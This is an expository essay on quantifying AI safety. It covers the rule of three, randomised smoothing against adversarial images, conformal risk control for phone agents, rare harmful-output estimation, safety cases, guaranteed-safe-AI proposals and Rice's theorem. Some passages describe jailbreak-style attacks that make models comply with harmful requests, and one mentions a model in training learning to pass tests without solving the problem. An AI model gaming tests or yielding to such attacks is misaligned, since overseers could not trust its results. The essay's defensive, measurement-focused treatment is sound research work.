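The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05, since any higher rate would have produced a violation at least 95 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

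p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The shop needs about 3,000 conversations without a violation to show that the rate is below 0.001, and about 3 billion to show that it is below one in a billion.

An agent with the violation rate of 0.0022 calculated earlier has a probability of 0.9978¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.11, of completing 1,000 conversations without a violation. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.003, which is correctly above the true rate. But a manager who concluded from the clean record that the agent never breaks the rule would be wrong, since the expected number of violations in the next 10,000 conversations is about 22.

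Good systems can also fail such a test. If the shop tolerates a violation rate of 0.005, 600 conversations without a violation are enough, but this agent would pass that test only 27 per cent of the time, although it meets the requirement. A longer test can allow some violations. With one violation in n conversations, the limit is about 4.7/n, so 950 conversations would be enough.

Testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This limit is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, confirming that a system meets it would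 take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief. For an observer who knows nothing beforehand, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only one half. To conclude from just 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million, an observer has to believe it almost from the start.

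Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 took 70 times that long. Even if a company's method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, the same kind of calculation gives only an 11/12 probability that the eleventh will be ultra-reliable.

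Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that judges each test can recognise a failure.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact network verifiers struggle with some image classifiers of a few million parameters. *Randomised smoothing* works on much larger networks because it certifies a modified version of the network. This version adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the majority answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

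Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the majority answer has probability p. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is a straight-line distance across all the input values together. The formula is a theorem, but the engineer has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate is statistical.

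With σ = 0.5, an error probability of 0.001 and noisy copies that all agree, 100 copies show that p is at least 0.933, which gives R = 0.75. A thousand copies give R = 1.23, and ten thousand give R = 1.60.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. An attacker can alter a picture so that such a model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers added noise to copies of the picture but not to the text, and a second language model judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, 100 copies gave about 60 per cent of the radius that 1,000 gave, much as in the calculation above, and took 2.8 seconds instead of 38. For one of the four requests shown in detail, most answers were harmful, so the method could not certify a refusal.

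The certified changes are small. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.23 spread evenly across all the values changes each one by less than 1/255. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so a product that runs the model once has no guarantee. The theory also assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, but a real judge's errors might mostly be failures to notice harm.

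Text is harder to smooth because words have no obvious equivalent of normally distributed noise. SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change. Its revised certificate allows for a small probability that the attack still succeeds.

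### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past cases with known outcomes to set a limit for new ones. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called conformal risk control for agents that operate mobile phones. (It is unrelated to the network verifier of the same name.) A trained model gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score. The agent acts if the score is at most the limit, τ. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or giving up.

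To choose τ, the engineer needs n past actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Let H(τ) be the number of harmful ones with a score of at most τ. The method picks the largest τ for which

(H(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the harm the user will tolerate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful and gets through. If the shop has 999 labelled refund calls and sets α at 1 per cent, it can choose the highest threshold that lets through nine harmful ones.

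The chance that the next action is both harmful and carried out is then at most α, even if the risk scores are poor. Poor scores only make the agent stop more often. Feng and colleagues report that their system met its target in tests that included 150 harmful and 150 ordinary phone tasks. They describe α as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula limits harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2 per cent of the actions it takes could be harmful at α = 1 per cent. Very small values of α are impractical because a limit of one in a billion would require about a billion labelled actions, much as under the rule of three.

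The main assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using school mathematics problems and a 5 per cent limit on errors. When the problems came in an adversarial order, conformal risk control exceeded the limit in all ten runs, with an error rate of 5.4 per cent. In another altered order, the rate reached 14.6 per cent. The paper's own method, which is designed to stay valid at every step of a sequence, stayed within the limit throughout.

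Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states this about its own method, which limits how far a new controller may depart from one already accepted as safe. An agent could keep its overall failure rate within a 1 per cent limit and still fail a small group of customers far more often.

Conformal methods need only a system's outputs, so the system's size hardly matters. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the statistical method that the verifier NNV uses for large networks is conformal.

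### Statistical model checking

When a system model has too many states to search, an engineer can run it at random many times and count how often the requirement fails. This is *statistical model checking*. If the runs are independent, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one, with error probability at most δ, after

k ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. Twenty refund orders with 3.5 billion reachable states need no more runs than one order with three, though each run may take longer.

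The formula requires 18,445 runs to estimate a probability within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact calculation that needs at most 9,701. That accuracy is too coarse to help much with the refund agent, whose violation rate is well below 0.01. For an accuracy of 0.001, the formula requires about 1.8 million runs, which is feasible with a simple simulation but would be expensive with a language model.

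Budde and colleagues also found that many tools are wrong more often than their stated error rates. Of the ten that let a user specify the accuracy of a probability in advance, only two used a sound method by default. The textbook confidence interval can cause such errors because its width depends on the variation in the sample. After 1,000 runs without a violation, it gives a rate of zero, plus or minus zero. In one of their examples, where a rare path with a very large value dominates the average, a supposed 95 per cent interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time.

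*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) compares the running time of two versions of a population simulation, one with only simple programmed agents and one in which a language model controls one of the agents. Each version needed 20 runs to produce an interval no wider than 0.1, which took 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it. At the slower speed, 9,701 runs would take about 50 days. Even 20 runs may be too few. By default, the tool, MultiVeStA, stops when the interval looks narrow enough, which can happen early by chance, and Budde and colleagues list this rule as unsound.

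### Estimating rare outputs

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so one good answer doesn't mean the next will be good. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examines a model that got every test sequence right when it always took the most likely next step. Model checking found failures that this test had missed. One was that the model gave some probability to low-confidence alternatives, which random sampling would sometimes select.

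In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of them when only its most likely answer was counted. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and even rare false alarms add up over so many samples. But the corresponding figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9 per cent, so false alarms can't explain most of the Llama result unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's answers.

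*Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of an answer x, q(x) the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the refund agent proposes a forbidden call with probability 0.0001 and the altered version does so with probability 0.2. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 would contain the call. Each of these gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 on average, so the estimate for the original agent is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. Five hundred answers from the original agent would most likely contain no forbidden call.

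In experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, and the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Each estimate also applies only to one exact request. Rewording the request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

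Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not alter the model. They pause many partly written answers, copy those that seem to be heading towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, their best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but its estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself. When the researchers grouped the answers at random, 91 per cent of runs gave an estimate of zero, even though that version is also correct on average.

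Their method has an advantage when the definition of harm changes. After the researchers widened the definition, their original samples still gave estimates within about 14 per cent of the reference. Samples reused from the method of Angell and colleagues gave less than half the true probability, because that method had concentrated on the original kind of harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that some other estimators return zero for the rarest behaviours because they never find an input that triggers them.

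Another approach is to extrapolate from test results to larger numbers of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, then fit a line to the ten riskiest. Under their formula, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹·⁸, or nearly 2 per cent, for 100,000.

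Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86 per cent of their misuse tests. This is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for approving a system. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests.

Such methods matter because so many people use language models. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

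### The case for each

The best argument for testing is that it needs no description of the system. In an earlier example, the shop's program recorded a confirmation whenever a reply contained "yes", so "yes, that's my order, but I want to keep it" allowed a refund. A proof that assumes the records are correct would miss this. If one customer in 200 writes a similar reply, 3,000 realistic test conversations will contain about 15 of them. Tests also exercise the unverified code around a proved core, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs.

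Testing can measure things that nobody can write as a formula. People can read a sample of conversations, judge whether the agent misled anyone, and estimate how often it happens. The shop can compare this rate with the cost of each failure and repeat the measurement after every update. For a frontier language model's behaviour in conversation, such estimates are usually the only numbers available.

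The best argument for proof is that it can catch failures too rare or too deliberate to appear in a sample. Suppose the payment service times out once in a million refunds and the agent then pays twice. Three thousand tests would almost certainly miss this, while a model checker that allows for a timeout finds it in a few steps. An attacker who discovers a phrase that tricks the agent can use it in every conversation, so its rarity among ordinary customers doesn't protect the agent. A proof that allows any input covers that phrase even if nobody thought of it.

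| | Proof | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Object covered | A system model | Usually the real system, sometimes a simulation |
| Assumptions | The model and specification match reality, and the verifier is sound | Test cases resemble later use, and the judge recognises failures |
| Scale | Limited by the number of states or the size of the network | Works at any size, but rare failures need many samples |
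| Changed conditions | Holds if the system model allows the change | Needs new samples or a correction for the change |
| Adversary | Covers every attack the system model allows | Covers the attacks sampled; smoothing covers all changes within R |
| Cost | Expert time to write the model, and sometimes long computation | Running and judging each trial |
| Typical failure | A valid proof about the wrong rule or system | A clean record that missed a rare or new case |

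*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes similar limits. It adds that tests may have little relevance to real use, and that a monitor often has no access to the correct answer while the system is running.

### Combining them in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can use whichever method suits each part of the problem.

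Suppose the shop wants to show that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 ends in an unconfirmed refund. Such a refund can go out in three ways: the guard allows a call without a recorded confirmation, the record is wrong, or the payment bypasses the guard.

1. For the guard, the shop has a proof like LeanGuard's that it never allows such a call.
2. For the records, staff compare 6,000 of them with what customers wrote and find no errors. The rule of three limits the error rate to 0.0005.
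3. For bypasses, staff trace the payments from 6,000 other conversations and find that all of them went through the guard, which gives another limit of 0.0005.

The two limits add up to 0.001. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the shop can be at least 90 per cent confident in the total. If it also allows a 1 per cent chance that the proof depends on a false assumption, its confidence falls to 89 per cent.

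That last 1 per cent is a guess, because engineers have little to base it on. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They still wanted safety cases to state confidence as a probability, because doubt about assumptions remains even when the calculation omits it. They had also warned in 1993 that combining evidence improves confidence only modestly, and not enough for requirements like 10⁻⁹.

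The case above also assumes honest customers. If some look for replies that the program misreads, the limit in step 2 no longer applies. The shop could replace free-form replies with a button that shows the amount and records the customer's choice. Much of step 2 would then depend on a small program that the shop could verify, rather than on a language model's reading of English.

Dantas and colleagues recommend stating requirements for agents as probabilities from the start, because the same prompt can lead an agent to take different actions. Only one of the 38 studies they reviewed, ProbGuard, did so.

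### What standards ask for

Safety standards disagree about how much to rely on statistics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at its highest safety level, though it acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

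Developers of aircraft software therefore don't have to demonstrate a failure rate. The 10⁻⁹ requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote excludes software faults, and developers follow prescribed practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini described DO-178B, the previous version, as setting a very low failure probability that nobody can prove and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some engineers they respect are also dissatisfied with existing approaches, but think it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and would rather see better practices. Others defend DO-178B with the same kind of argument that Littlewood and Strigini made, saying that since nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, it was right to certify software without one.

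Standards for AI are less settled. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. For self-driving vehicles, UL 4600 calls for a safety case. The workshop's list of standards efforts includes two aviation documents on AI: a taxonomy of terms from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, and a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Both are groundwork for certifying learned components. Certification will need a way to combine proofs about parts of an aircraft with test results for the rest.

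## Guarantees for whole systems acting in the world

The shop's safety case concerns one kind of harm, and software records every payment it depends on. An AI that designs molecules or helps to run a power grid could do harm in many more ways, and no log would record them all. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of such systems should still have to supply a quantitative guarantee, under standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with such a guarantee, built from three parts:

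- a *world model*, which predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, for instance by limiting the probability of harm;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee again has the form M ⊨ φ, but M must now cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so the AI that produced it may remain a black box.

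### The levels

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' impressions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | English text that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
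| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | A description proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some terms | Automated search for failures, using only outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
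| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a guarantee strong only at verifier level 8 or above. A refund guard like LeanGuard is at specification level 3 and verifier level 9. The formula "always (pedestrian → stop)", with a network deciding what counts as a pedestrian, is at specification level 4. At that level, a proof can be valid even if the network has the wrong meaning for "pedestrian". A system can mix levels, for example by describing its sensors rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

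People are the hardest part to describe, because a readable and accurate predictor of human behaviour would amount to a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The agent's choice of tools was left open in the same way in the refund example. A wider set makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also makes the verifier reject more plans.

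The world model may still be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan satisfies the specification for n steps. The real system then satisfies it with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.0001, this is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000. An operator could therefore approve the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A monitor could also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ. But someone still has to estimate ε, which the formula takes as given.

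One proposed application is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would require rejecting sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins and accepting those that benefit health. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and an AI would have to verify that the risk from each order stays below a conservative limit. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a much narrower application, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could verify a program that checks orders against a list much as they would verify a refund guard, but the proof would not cover pathogens missing from the list. The broader proposal would cover those pathogens, but it requires a world model that does not exist.

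### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so the abilities the project was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The agency then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. The gatekeeper was meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chat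 access, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes that assumption as falsified. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme now develops open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs, and it is due to end in late 2027. It also funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. The first call for these projects closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA has since said it will announce the winners "in the coming months". Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly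 run over the internet. Such a firewall would be valuable, but it would limit what attackers can do to one piece of software without bounding the probability that an AI harms somebody.

In the thesis, Ammann still aims for specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and for descriptions that combine software, physical processes and neural networks. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to audit.

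### World models that agents learn

If people can't write an adequate world model, an agent might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that verify their world models while learning them. The agent would also estimate its *abstraction error*, the gap between the simplified model and the real environment, and the verifier would use this estimate to determine where its results can be trusted.

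In one example, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse. It has trained mainly in the central corridor, and its world model predicts that a shortcut it has rarely used is fast and safe. But forklifts use the shortcut at times when the robot has never been there. An ordinary planner would choose the shortcut, while Delgrange's verifier would mark it as uncertified until the robot had collected more data.

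When something entirely new happens, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program for a probabilistic model checker, which would return any counterexamples for the language model to fix. Researchers have built several of the pieces, including methods that learn world models with a measured abstraction error and methods that accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every world model that fits the data. But Delgrange presents the full system as a vision. Existing error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment, and the shortcut violates both assumptions.

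Even good predictions would not be enough to guarantee safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a model can keep everything it needs to predict reward and still lose a fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. A planner makes this worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic. A world model that is right 99 per cent of the time on recorded journeys could be wrong much more often on the journeys a planner picks.

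### Objections from physics, biology and engineering

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating both for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single minimal cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

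Even with perfect rules, a simulation needs data on the starting state. Dickson's example is a brain-mapping project that Google finished in 2024. It took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct the map by hand.

Dickson also looked for precedents in engineering and found guarantees only about software. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If proofs removed that fifth, about four missions in ten would still fail. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment. A buyer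 who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still can't tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, reaches similar conclusions in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Adding a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

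Hatfield-Dodds also considers an easier fallback, in which AI writes verified software for people to use instead of a generally capable AI. Such software is welcome wherever it works well, but it won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so developers who want those abilities will use the learned system anyway. Restricting AI to being a tool is also unstable. Once a tool can answer "what is the best action to take?", a user can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop that carries out each answer.

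### The replies

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, some of which he had set out earlier with Ben Goldhaber, another co-author. He argues that engineers can design new systems that can be verified, instead of having to verify existing ones. His main aim is to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, using software with no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Controls built into verified hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI can use.

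On physics, Omohundro replied that the Standard Model and general relativity together already describe everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models grounded in them. Even if so, this doesn't answer the objection, because nobody can calculate from those laws how a drug affects a patient, and chemists and engineers use experiments at the scale they care about to help choose their approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

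Proponents of these guarantees also answer the charge that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI needs to find only one harmful plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan it might propose. The AI's knowledge might also be in weights that nobody can read. Their remaining argument, that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit, is sound and a good reason to write the assumptions down, though this doesn't make them true.

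Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and believed that this would make many safety applications possible. This has happened for software, where Claude's proofs about 123 libraries would have been unaffordable with human labour. These proofs weaken the complaint that verified software is uncompetitive, at least where ordinary code can do the job. No such code recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does, so that part of Hatfield-Dodds's argument still holds. It also remains true that nobody can verify the weights of a large model, since network verifiers still handle only far smaller ones. A guard or a proof checker avoids this difficulty by examining outputs.

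Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling, and so far that is roughly what has happened. A million more lines of Lean would not show what an unknown protein does in the gut, or that a machine matches its description. Ammann lists showing that a machine matches its description as an open problem, because a proof is useful to a regulator only if there is good reason to believe it applies to the actual system.

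Another participant in the debate raised a problem that arises even when everything is software. A proof that a program withstands attacks concerns the program's own behaviour, but it is much harder to prove that the program harms nothing else. The refund agent might send an ordinary request to a supplier's old database and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. To rule this out, a proof would need an exact description of every system the agent can reach. Better theorem proving doesn't supply those descriptions, so this objection seems to me the strongest reason to expect guarantees about named harms through known channels, rather than about harm in general.

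### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that the obstacle is mathematical, so no amount of data or computing power could remove it. They usually rely on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953.

A program computes a *partial function*: it returns an output for some inputs and may run forever on others. Let P be any set of such functions, for example those that never approve an unconfirmed refund. If at least one computable function belongs to P and at least one doesn't, then

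no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes belongs to P.

The theorem concerns only what a program does. An algorithm can easily decide some properties of how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

To see why the theorem holds for the refund rule, suppose that a program D could decide it for every program.

1. Take any program A and any input w. Write a program T that first runs A on w and ignores the result.
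2. If A finishes, T approves an unconfirmed refund. If A never finishes, T never approves anything.
3. T therefore breaks the rule exactly when A finishes on w, so D's verdict on T reveals whether A finishes.

Deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it, so D can't exist.

This rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program obeys the rule, and an engineer can choose which program to build. Even T is easy to repair by adding a guard that checks for an unused confirmation before every approval. The combined program then obeys the rule whether or not A finishes, so the proof doesn't have to settle whether it does. However, a sound verifier that always gives an answer must be incomplete, meaning that it fails to confirm some safe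 programs. Their developers then have to rewrite them in a form the verifier can handle.

### The argument that verifiably safe general AI is impossible

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. It defines a general AI as one that can compute anything a computer can and can modify itself without restriction. Safety is a set P of functions, as in Rice's theorem. A rule Φ turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). Φ must be computable, always produce a next version, and treat programs with the same behaviour alike.

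The central theorem adds two conditions. Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe and remains so after rewriting. (A similar proof works for rules, such as the refund rule, that a silent program satisfies.) Then no algorithm can decide for every program x whether

x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe.

The proof uses Rice's theorem. Whether this equivalence holds depends only on the function that x computes, and it holds for the program that never answers but fails for the safe program that becomes unsafe.

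Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when the current version of a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and rewriting it produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always replies "unsafe" is correct.

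At least for some rewriting rules, no algorithm can predict in every case whether a program's new version will be safe. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers input 0, and each new version treats input 0 as the old one treated input 1. The new version is then safe exactly when the old one answers input 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program, even if the program is known to answer input 0.

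The key assumption is unrestricted self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if the system may make only certain changes, though this would remove some of its capacity for self-improvement. The shop could let its agent rewrite its prompts, plans and even weights every night, but not the guard or the route to the payment service. A single proof about the guard would then cover every version of the agent, even if its behaviour never stopped changing. The agent would no longer be general in the paper's sense, but it could still be general in the usual sense of being good at many different things, since writing software or proving theorems doesn't require sending unconfirmed refunds.

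The paper also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor that can assess everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI, so it needs a supervisor too. Proof assistants can avoid this regress, because a small kernel can check a proof from an AI far more capable than itself. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts requiring such proofs as another sacrifice, since the AI can't take a safe action whose proof is too long to check.

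According to the paper, verification takes time, so an AI that starts using each new version immediately will act for a while without a certificate. An operator can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the new one has passed. This warning matters even if one disagrees with the paper's main conclusion.

### Symbols as an interface

The refund guard works because it ignores nearly everything about a conversation. Sun's warning that no reasoning can recover a distinction the description leaves out therefore applies to it.

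The lost detail need not make a system unsafe. If a guard can't distinguish a situation that calls for a refund from one that calls for a refusal, it can refuse both. The shop then turns away some customers who deserve a refund, but pays nobody wrongly. Over-approximation in model checking is cautious in the same way. This caution fails when the engineer doesn't realise that a situation exists, as with the customer whose "yes" was not a confirmation.

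Sun bases a prediction about the future of logic on the essay's *Compression Principle*, the idea that explicit reasoning makes up for some of what a simplified model leaves out. People relied on explicit reasoning because computers were too weak to hold detailed models of the world. As learned models keep more of the detail, explicit reasoning will be needed less. At a junction used only by self-driving cars, for example, each car could track all the others and decide directly whether to go, so the cars would need no traffic lights. Pedestrians, traffic engineers and regulators would still need them, because they can't read the cars' internal models. Sun expects symbolic methods in general to serve mainly as an interface for people, as these traffic lights would.

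Mathematics is the best counterexample. The definition of a prime number is complete, yet the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 ran to 17 million lines. The reasoning worked out consequences already contained in the definitions rather than making up for missing information, so a more detailed model of the primes would not have helped. Similarly, the three variables of the refund tool that could pay twice held every relevant fact, but the engineer still needed a search to find the fault.

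Symbolic tools are also becoming part of how AI systems work. Ammann wants proof infrastructure designed for a time when AI agents use it more than people do. Dalrymple says in the interview with ARIA that a model in training can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but that cheating is much harder when a trusted kernel has to check a proof that covers all cases. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that the US defence research agency DARPA considers systems with reasoning components added onto a language model weakly assured, and that its CLARA programme seeks to integrate learning and reasoning tightly instead. CLARA began inviting proposals only in February 2026, so it does not yet provide evidence that this approach works.

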